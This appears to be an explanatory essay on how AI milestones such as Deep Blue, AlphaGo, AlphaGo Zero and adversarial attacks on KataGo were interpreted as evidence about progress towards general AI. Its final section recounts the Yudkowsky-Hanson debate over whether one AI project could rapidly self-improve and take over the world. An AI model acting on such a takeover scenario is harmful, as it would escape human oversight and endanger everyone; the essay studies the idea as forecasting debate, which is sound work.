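People had wrongly taken chess as a guide to which tasks are hard for AI. Deep Blue could defeat Kasparov but could not recognise a chess piece. The 2014 notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group* summarise Bostrom's observation in *Superintelligence* that tasks people considered intellectually demanding, such as board games, had turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem easy to people, such as identifying objects, had turned out to be hard.

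This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his explanation that perception and movement evolved over a billion years. People perceive and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. Deliberate reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it. A task's difficulty for humans is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

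The ordering of tasks by difficulty was not permanent. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists image recognition among the successes of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. The more lasting lesson is that people greatly overestimate the difficulty of some tasks and greatly underestimate that of others.

### The first tasks to fall are the overestimated ones

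In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that these errors make AI's early achievements systematically misleading. People don't know how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a machine can do it with less. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He called this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to claim on it.

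To see how large the effect can be, suppose researchers rate ten tasks as equally hard, each with a difficulty of 100. Difficulty here means the level of general ability a machine needs to do the task. The researchers are right on average, but each task's true difficulty differs from 100 by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of such tasks have a true difficulty between 80 and 120.

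As AI improves, it solves the easiest task first. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected true difficulty of the first task solved is 100 − 1.54 × 20, or about 69.

At the first success, AI has reached about 69, and the other nine tasks have an average difficulty of about 103. Anyone who takes that success at face value will think that AI has reached 100 and that the other nine tasks are about to follow. This mistake can happen even when nobody is biased. The estimates were right on average across the ten tasks, but the first success came on the easiest one.

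The size of the effect depends on how uncertain people are and how many tasks they are watching. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 20, the first task computers mastered would have an expected difficulty of about 92, and mastering it would be nearly as significant as it seemed. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 20, the expected difficulty would be about 50. The example also assumes that people work equally hard on every task. Chess attracted decades of tournaments and then IBM's money, which is another reason computers mastered it early.

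Yudkowsky accepted that the 1997 match had taught people something about progress in AI. But given how Deep Blue worked, he thought the main lesson was that "it is surprisingly possible to play chess without easy-to-generalize techniques". He cared more about the methods than the game's prestige, so he reacted differently to AlphaGo, whose techniques looked relatively general.

### When critics move the goalposts

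Many AI researchers regard this sort of reasoning as an excuse. Researchers joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented", and Davies (2006) complains in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, a blog post for the anniversary of the match, that people stop seeing an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a program has it.

*A very short history of some times we solved AI* (Togelius, 2020) satirizes the same pattern. It begins with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and continues through Deep Blue and AlphaGo to the language model GPT-3. Each milestone comes with an excited announcement that the task surely required real intelligence. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher, doesn't mind that the standard for intelligence keeps changing. When a machine masters a task without being generally intelligent,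 people discover that the task didn't require general intelligence, and Togelius thinks AI has taught us more about intelligence in this way than psychology has.

Whether it is fair to change the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it depends on the critic's reason. A year before Deep Blue won its match, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, told students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written after the match proved him wrong, McDermott (1997) agreed with the critics that the machine was not really intelligent but rejected their usual argument that it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves.

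McDermott replied that any explanation of intelligence must eventually refer to small steps that are not intelligent in themselves, such as the firing of a single neuron. If a grandmaster's skill came mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 remembered ones, the grandmaster would experience this as insight, because the right position would simply come to mind. People would call a computer that did the same thing blind, because they could watch it laboriously check all 10,000. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent, and withheld more credit only because it was so narrow.

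The objection that Deep Blue "only searches" is a complaint about its having a visible mechanism. Every program has one, so the objection would apply even to a machine that could do everything. No result could prove a critic who relies on it wrong, and the complaint about moving goalposts is justified. The other objection, that Deep Blue works only for chess, may not be true of the next program, and anyone can check whether it is.

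The complaint also becomes stronger as successes accumulate. In the example of the ten tasks, AI has reached a level of only about 69 when it succeeds at the first task, but about 80 at the second and 98 at the fifth. When it succeeds at the last, it has reached about 131, well above the 100 that people originally thought each task would need. Adverse selection is a good reason to discount the first success but not the tenth, especially if one system achieved them all.

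### Naming Go in advance

In a LessWrong discussion from before AlphaGo, a poster with a background in pure mathematics doubted that there had been meaningful progress towards general AI. The poster said in advance that strong evidence of such progress would be a program that could find proofs of the Sylow theorems, a set of results in algebra with short but ingenious proofs. As far as the poster knew, no program at the time could prove anything beyond routine theorems without human help or heavy specialisation.

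A commenter objected that this ignored everything in between. The commenter considered chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, passable translation and self-driving cars significant, and suggested some future milestones: beating the world champion at Go, much better translation, much more efficient theorem provers and strong general game players. The commenter thought all of these could happen before a program could reproduce every human proof and would still be significant progress.

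The poster agreed that intermediate milestones exist but asked how far the ones already passed were from the goal. The poster argued that researchers' understanding should be measured against what general AI requires, rather than against what they understood in the past. Researchers may understand much more than they used to and still understand only a small part of what they need. The commenter conceded that this was fair. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure progress by milestones, because nobody knows how much general AI requires in total.

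Others in the discussion used chess to question the poster's own test. One participant expected mathematical ingenuity to be among the last things that AI would achieve before reaching human level. Another explained this intuition by saying that mathematics takes exceptional brainpower and that even most very intelligent people can't do it well. This participant added "Just like chess", and later confirmed that the comparison was meant as a warning. If the rarity of chess skill among humans was a bad measure of how hard chess would be for AI, the same could be true of mathematics.

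A test chosen in advance can still be a poor one. The poster's test had a weakness that was easy to miss at the time. Textbooks contain proofs of the Sylow theorems, so a model trained on enough text might reproduce them from memory. Theorems with no published proof would have made a better test. Similarly, "beat the world champion at Go" did not specify how. A Deep Blue for Go, with special chips and hand-written rules, would have met the standard, but researchers would have learned little more from it than from the original.

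### The first-step fallacy

Yudkowsky treats a narrow success as weak evidence of progress towards general AI. Some critics outside the AI safety community go further, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that such successes were steps towards general AI at all.

Dreyfus had criticised the field since the 1960s. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), he identified a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and already saw signs of stagnation in game playing, translation and pattern recognition. He later called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is the belief that AI has been moving along a continuum that ends in true intelligence, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".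 His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021, listing the belief that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general intelligence as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. Her examples are IBM's question-answering system Watson, GPT-3, and Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, sees common sense as the obstacle, because a program can improve indefinitely at a narrow task without acquiring any.

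The monkey comparison is persuasive because climbing and rocketry have nothing in common. It works as an argument about AI only if narrow and general methods also have nothing in common, and that has to be shown case by case. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 LessWrong post, replies that narrow tasks are "slightly generalizable". Techniques for searching a tree of moves carry over to other problems with the same structure, and the reviewer thinks this is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, a later program that also played Atari games.

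The reviewer also offered some deliberately crude guesses. If chess-like tasks are 1 in 100,000 of the things a general intelligence should be able to do, a chess program is 0.001% of the way there. The reviewer put GPT-3 at 1%, which is 1,000 times the chess program's figure and only a factor of 100 below the goal. Measured in multiples, GPT-3 is therefore closer to general intelligence than to the chess program. Measuring this way favours the reviewer's conclusion, since on an ordinary scale 1% is still very close to zero, but the reviewer was right that narrowness comes in degrees.

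The reviewer nonetheless accepted that the first-step fallacy is real. Researchers tend to fit their methods too closely to the task in front of them, so an advance looks more general than it is. They also expect progress to continue at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns. Deep Blue is a good example. The main thing it shared with later, more general systems was the idea of searching ahead, which Shannon had published in 1950, and the parts that IBM added were the hardest to reuse.

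Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, with no new chips or rules. Among its successors, GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4 on the ten-area scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. So far, calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence has been closer to the truth than saying the same of Deep Blue.

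## Did AlphaGo change safety researchers' minds?

AlphaGo changed some safety researchers' minds considerably and others' hardly at all. Its methods looked more general than Deep Blue's, and much of the disagreement was about how general they really were.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, too many for Deep Blue's approach of examining nearly everything. A Go program also can't get a rough idea of who is ahead by counting pieces, as a chess program can. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained neural networks to deal with both problems. A policy network proposes moves, so the program can ignore most of the alternatives. A value network evaluates positions, so the program doesn't have to look ahead to the end of the game.

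DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 57% of expert moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then improved by playing against its own earlier versions. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

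The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team solved this by training the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

AlphaGo combined the two networks through Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the best Go programs already used. The search explores possible continuations one at a time. At each turn in a continuation, it follows the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

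score = Q + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

- Q is the average result so far of the continuations that include the move, treated here as a chance of winning.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of times the search has already tried the move.
- c is a constant that determines how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 2. The search has tried move A 99 times, with an average result of 0.55, and the policy network gives A a probability of 0.4. A's score is 0.55 + 2 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or 0.558. The search has tried move B only three times, with an average result of 0.50, and the network gives B a probability of 0.2. B's score is 0.50 + 2 × 0.2 ÷ 4, or 0.60, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so the search will keep trying B only if its results improve.

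When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo's value network estimates the position's value, and a much faster, cruder move-picker plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move that led to the position. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues thought this was perhaps closer to how people play. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, also argued that the program captured elements of human intuition.

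### The results and what people had expected

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A stronger version that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, losing the fourth game.

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional Go player was at least a decade away. In 2014, Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

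The match against Lee was much less of a surprise than the one against Fan. The day before it began, the average forecasts on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another public prediction site, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Lee first expected to win 5–0. He reportedly lowered this to 4–1 after learning how the program worked (Conn 2016, *The Human Dethroning Continues*). For anyone who followed the forecasts, most of the surprise had therefore come in January, before the match that made AlphaGo famous.

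### The argument on LessWrong

On 27 January 2016, the day of DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time might remain before AGI, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. Human masters play Go largely by intuition, which he attributed to a learning method in the brain that transfers well to new tasks. If deep learning could do something similar at Go, and a single design could also learn dozens of Atari games, then artificial networks might be starting to generalise as the brain does. He thought current algorithms were "touching on keystone, foundational aspects" of human intelligence.

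AlphaGo's result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Yudkowsky said he had previously told people in private that this kind of jump would be a warning sign, though he did not conclude that deep learning alone would lead to AGI. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in computer programming.

In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong thread about the announcement, one commenter replied that this argument "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would have supported false alarms in the past. When computers beat the best chess players, someone could have said that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence and the rest was engineering, since chess players have the same kind of brain as Go players. Someone could have said the same when Go programs reached the level of strong amateurs, since professionals have the same kind of brain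 as amateurs. The commenter also pointed out that people can learn from a single example and in changing conditions, which neural networks could not yet do without a lot of engineering for each task.

The objection exposes a weak step in Yudkowsky's argument. A program can match people at a task without doing it the way they do, so beating them at Go does not show that AlphaGo shares the brain's general way of learning. But Yudkowsky had also cited the Atari games that similar networks had learned to play, and Deep Blue's chess chips had no comparable results on other tasks. That part of his argument does not depend on how people play Go.

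Another commenter called AlphaGo "a big deal for Go" but not for AGI. Go, like chess, involves no chance or hidden information, and the core techniques were not particularly new. The commenter thought AlphaGo was a significant step if AGI would come from large, fast neural networks, but probably not if AGI needed some undiscovered master algorithm. These two possibilities lead to different predictions, and so far the first looks closer to the truth. The models that reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 olympiad problems were large neural networks, although their developers had added many ideas that AlphaGo lacked.

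A third participant called the result "another sign that AGI is near" and rejected the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. The participant estimated that a top professional has seen between 100,000 and a million games, and argued that AlphaGo, which had studied 160,000 human games, had learned from a similar amount of experience but much faster. One reader objected that even 100,000 games in ten years would mean 27 a day.

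A bigger problem with the comparison is that it leaves out most of the self-play. DeepMind generated 30 million games for the value network, at least 30 times the highest estimate of how many the professional had seen. AlphaGo did need far more experience than a person, but most of it was easy to generate because it came from self-play.

A main point of dispute was how much the result depended on Go programs being able to practice so easily. One commenter took it to mean that AI could now learn to outperform people at any task, given enough training data. Others replied that enough data can be hard to get. For example, data about the American economy in the 1950s may be of little use for understanding the economy today, so an economic model can never have as many relevant examples as a Go program. Someone else pointed out that automated theorem proving had no suitable data. The olympiad results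 suggest that the shortage in theorem proving did not last.

One critic, who worked in machine learning, thought AlphaGo should move people's forecasts "very little in a sooner direction". The critic considered Go a toy problem because it avoids the hardware, laws and economics that make it hard to build a car or a robot. The critic would have worried more about strong incentives to fund complete real-world systems, with enough talented people to keep improving them. The critic also accused others in the thread of changing their views because Yudkowsky had changed his, but they denied it.

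### How far above the trend was AlphaGo?

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was cautious at first. In January he told Conn that it was hard to say whether the result was as big as Kasparov's defeat, because Fan was considerably weaker than the world's best player. After Lee lost the first game, Russell said that the core techniques of deep learning were "surprisingly powerful". He was especially impressed that AlphaGo was better than all previous programs even without looking ahead. Silver and colleagues had claimed only that, without looking ahead, its networks matched the best earlier programs.

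Selman, who had praised AlphaGo's combination of techniques in January, went further in March, saying the win suggested that progress in AI was "clearly accelerating", although a single match cannot show this. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to work out how far AlphaGo had departed from the trend after allowing for its hardware, data and staff. He concluded that people should be slightly less impressed than they were.

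Much of the adjustment was for hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks. With one GPU, the program had an Elo rating of around 2,200, and with 280 it was well over 3,000. A player with a 200-point lead in Elo is expected to win about three-quarters of games, and one with an 800-point lead about 99%. So the same algorithm could play at an amateur or a professional level, depending on the hardware. The one-GPU version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier commercial programs.

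DeepMind had also assigned 15 to 20 people to the project, while Facebook had one or two working on its own Go program. Some of DeepMind's team were experts in computer Go, and they gave the search some hand-crafted features. Brundage would have considered the result more significant if DeepMind had simply applied its Atari program to Go and done equally well.

Not everyone had expected a ten-year wait. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, only one year too early. About a year before the announcement, Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Progress had also sped up shortly before AlphaGo's win. Facebook's program had used deep learning to gain two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

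Brundage did not claim to have shown that AlphaGo was exactly on trend. Nobody had modelled how quickly Go programs should improve with a given amount of hardware, data and effort, so there was no proper baseline. The evidence suggests that hardware explains only part of the gap. Facebook's largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo that won 494 of 495 games, yet it played only at a strong amateur level. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's version had fewer CPUs, but AlphaGo's method seems to have made much better use of its hardware.

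Someone who wants to know whether researchers have found a better algorithm should adjust for hardware, but someone forecasting when AGI will arrive has less reason to, because companies can choose to spend much more on AGI too. Brundage himself thought the effect of hardware was an important finding, since it showed that existing methods improve greatly with more computing power. He suggested that if the project had happened 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken the same algorithm from amateur to superhuman play in one leap.

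Brundage also used the trend to predict the result of the match against Lee. AlphaGo had only two seconds per move in DeepMind's hardware tests, but would have several minutes against Lee. Extending the trend to about five minutes per move gave a rating of roughly 3,500, close to Lee's own. Because DeepMind had also been improving the algorithm, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", and it won.

On general AI, Brundage wrote that progress had mostly been in "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would have to transfer what it learned from one task to another, and in his view research on such transfer had not yet produced a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

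### Yudkowsky's essay on the match

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) uses the match mainly to illustrate ideas about agents far more capable than people. Yudkowsky wrote it after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third.

Several of the ideas start from the fact that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Human players usually try to build a visible lead, so commentators saw even positions and apparent mistakes in games that AlphaGo may have been steadily winning. Yudkowsky took this as an example of how a highly optimised strategy can discard features that people had assumed were part of the goal.

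Yudkowsky then dismissed the professionals who thought they saw AlphaGo making errors ("Ha ha") and argued that people should not trust such judgments. If an expert thinks the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, the expert should conclude that they misjudged X or Y. He called this property of AlphaGo's play instrumental efficiency and compared it to the stock market, where share prices are sometimes wrong but an ordinary investor can't tell in which direction.

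People may not understand a superhuman plan even when they see it. Yudkowsky imagined people in the 11th century who were looking for ways to cool a house and came across a diagram of an air conditioner. They would throw it away, because they did not know how pressure and heat are related. Similarly, professionals who saw AlphaGo's moves often could not tell why they were good until much later in the game, if at all. He expected superhuman plans to be even harder to understand in the real world, where nobody knows all the rules.

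In the essay, Yudkowsky also saw AlphaGo's progress from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months as a rough illustration of how quickly a more general AI might improve. He thought AI would spend little time near human level, and early in the match he said that a 3–2 result would surprise him most. Brundage's figures support him here, since more hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Yudkowsky also argued that the match favoured his side in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one company could pull far ahead of the rest. AlphaGo Zero soon revived that dispute.

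Yudkowsky had held most of these ideas for years, and the match did little to test them. He acknowledged, for example, that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, because it had no model of its human opponent. But the fourth game, in which AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost, did test the claim about mistakes.

He added a note at the top of the essay saying that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid. He proposed "Kasparov Window" as a name for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can understand and exploit. He said this range might be wider than he had thought.

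He still believed the argument held for chess, where programs had been far better than people for years. The blocked position that Stockfish wrongly rates as winning is a rare counterexample.

### The verdict in 2017

Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo again in the 2017 essay that contained his adverse-selection argument. Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo had mostly led him to think that existing techniques were likely to go further towards generality than he had expected. It had also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because he would have expected any impressive general learning ability that machines would struggle to match to show up in Go.

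He was more careful about timing than he had been in January 2016. He wrote that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that a computer Go champion reliably appears about ten years before AGI, but nobody knows this. The piece in *Nature* that counted current systems as AGI appeared ten years after DeepMind's announcement. That roughly matches the gap in his example, but one Earth is a very small sample, and people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

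Some others became more worried too. One commenter on the 2017 essay had listed Go among the things to expect shortly before the end, and was "far more worried" after AlphaGo won, though much less so than many people the commenter had talked to. Few of those who changed their minds published probabilities from both before and after the match, so it is hard to say how much their forecasts moved.

### Finding flaws in superhuman play

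Years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, tested whether people could find flaws in Go programs much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which had learned mainly by self-play.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see the network's internal settings. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

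The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

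Researchers measure a Go program's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. With 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary otherwise played Go terribly, and even human amateurs could beat it. But its strategy was easy to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

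This contradicts the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim. Anyone who saw that the ring was about to be captured but deferred to KataGo's 99% confidence would have been wrong, and the flaw was simple enough for a person to understand and use. But he was right that people are bad at finding such flaws just by watching. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

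Nobody has shown that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had the same flaw, but it may well have, because people have used the ring attack against several other strong Go programs with similar designs. Another team trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games, even when the replica used 800 visits.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which an attack was under way. The original adversary then almost never won, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

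Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was this practice on known attacks, which KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. Another was nine rounds in which the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, a different kind of network that might not share the weakness. In each case, the researchers then trained new attackers:

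| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New type of ring, found by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
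| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After the nine rounds, the fresh attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took much less computing power than finding it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but none of their defended programs was as robust as a human player.

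A program's average strength is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when an opponent can choose the situation. KataGo practised mostly against copies of itself, which had the same blind spot and so would rarely have exposed it. Wang and colleagues warn of similar failures in self-driving cars and automated trading, though they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expect reliability to be even harder outside Go, because Go has fixed rules and gives an attacker few options.

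The ring attacks also weaken Yudkowsky's suggestion in January 2016 that networks like AlphaGo's might be starting to generalise as the brain does. KataGo's developer thought the network might have learned a rule for judging small groups of stones that fails on larger ones. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. Even after training on many examples of the ring, KataGo still lost when the ring's size or contents changed. Human players can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, and these variations give them little extra trouble.

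## Did AlphaGo Zero show that AI abilities can rise suddenly?

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random moves and learned only by self-play. After three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this supported his side of a long argument with Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it was hardly evidence either way.

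### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero differed from the earlier program. AlphaGo Zero was trained on no human games and used no hand-made features, only the positions of the stones. It did not use a fast, crude move-picker to play positions out to the end. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. For any position, this network gives a probability for each move and predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

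The network learns by imitating the program's own search. Before each move in a training game, the program explores 1,600 continuations, using a simpler version of AlphaGo's tree search. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 10%, but continuations that start with B turn out better. The search might then try B 1,000 times and A 400 times, which is 62.5% and 25% of the total. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards those shares, and its prediction towards the actual result, by reducing this error:

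error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a), summed over all moves a

- z is the result of the game, +1 or −1.
- v is the result that the network predicted.
- π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a.
- p(a) is the probability that the network gave move a.

If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part of the error is 0.64. A prediction of 0.8 would have reduced it to 0.04. (The full formula also penalises large values in the network's settings.)

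The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning to copy them. The improved network then guides the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero still used some human knowledge. The team gave it the exact rules, a scoring method, a network that matched the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important.

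### The foom debate

"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI rapidly improving itself until it is far smarter than anything else. He and Hanson debated the idea on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson summarises the claim he rejects, which is that a "small project machine in a basement" could become powerful enough to take over the world in a weekend or so.

Yudkowsky's main example was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so most of the difference must come from better algorithms. If evolution could gain that much by improving the design of a mind, an AI that redesigned itself might gain far more.

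He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to k more, one initial improvement results in a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, but it has no limit if k is 1 or more. A modest change in an AI's design or hardware could therefore have an enormous effect if it pushed k past 1.

Hanson gave culture more of the credit for human success. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge accumulated across generations, and that change may happen only once. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his thought experiment about a group of people with improved brains living alone in a forest. Hanson expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because it has so much more knowledge. He thought AI would likewise need thousands of small insights, shared among a large community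 of builders, so no single project could get far ahead.

Hanson also argued from history, counting only three sudden and lasting increases in the overall growth rate in the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought that each came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that the gains had spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky objected that people can always choose a different set of past events to compare AI with. Hanson replied that economists had at least tested their categories on real problems.

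### Yudkowsky's argument in 2017

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group he co-founded, Yudkowsky starts with the human knowledge that DeepMind had discarded. People had developed Go tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, this kind of accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, yet the program became stronger without it.

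DeepMind's own ratings suggest that better design mattered more than getting rid of human games:

| Version | Date | Chips used in play | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | No | 5,185 |

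AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. It had already made 77% of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. As Yudkowsky said, the program turned out not to need human knowledge, but that knowledge had not been holding it back very much.

Hanson also doubted that an AI system's architecture, or basic design, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler architecture than its predecessors and played better. When Silver and colleagues tested the changes separately, merging the two networks added about 600 Elo points, and so did switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of games. Such large gains from single ideas favour Yudkowsky's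 view. But other researchers had developed residual networks for image recognition, so one of the two ideas had spread between projects in the way Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky also argued that a single lab should not have been able to pull so far ahead if progress needed components from a whole market of companies. He thought if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. But DeepMind's lead over the public did not last long. KataGo, a similar program, was public by 2019. DeepMind had published its method, so KataGo's release is weak evidence about how long a secretive lab could stay ahead.

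The speed of the gains impressed Yudkowsky most. In two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to being so strong that DeepMind moved on from human opponents. Most of his original argument had relied on AI that improves its own design, but AlphaGo Zero changed only the settings of its network, using a learning algorithm that DeepMind's researchers wrote. Yudkowsky concluded that something like foom, a sudden and very large rise in AI ability, might not require self-improvement. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

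Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise endlessly. He answered that humans had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn the game. In his view, Hanson's side would now have to assume that the real world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. He wanted to "write down this new world-wrecking assumption" and watch for evidence against it.

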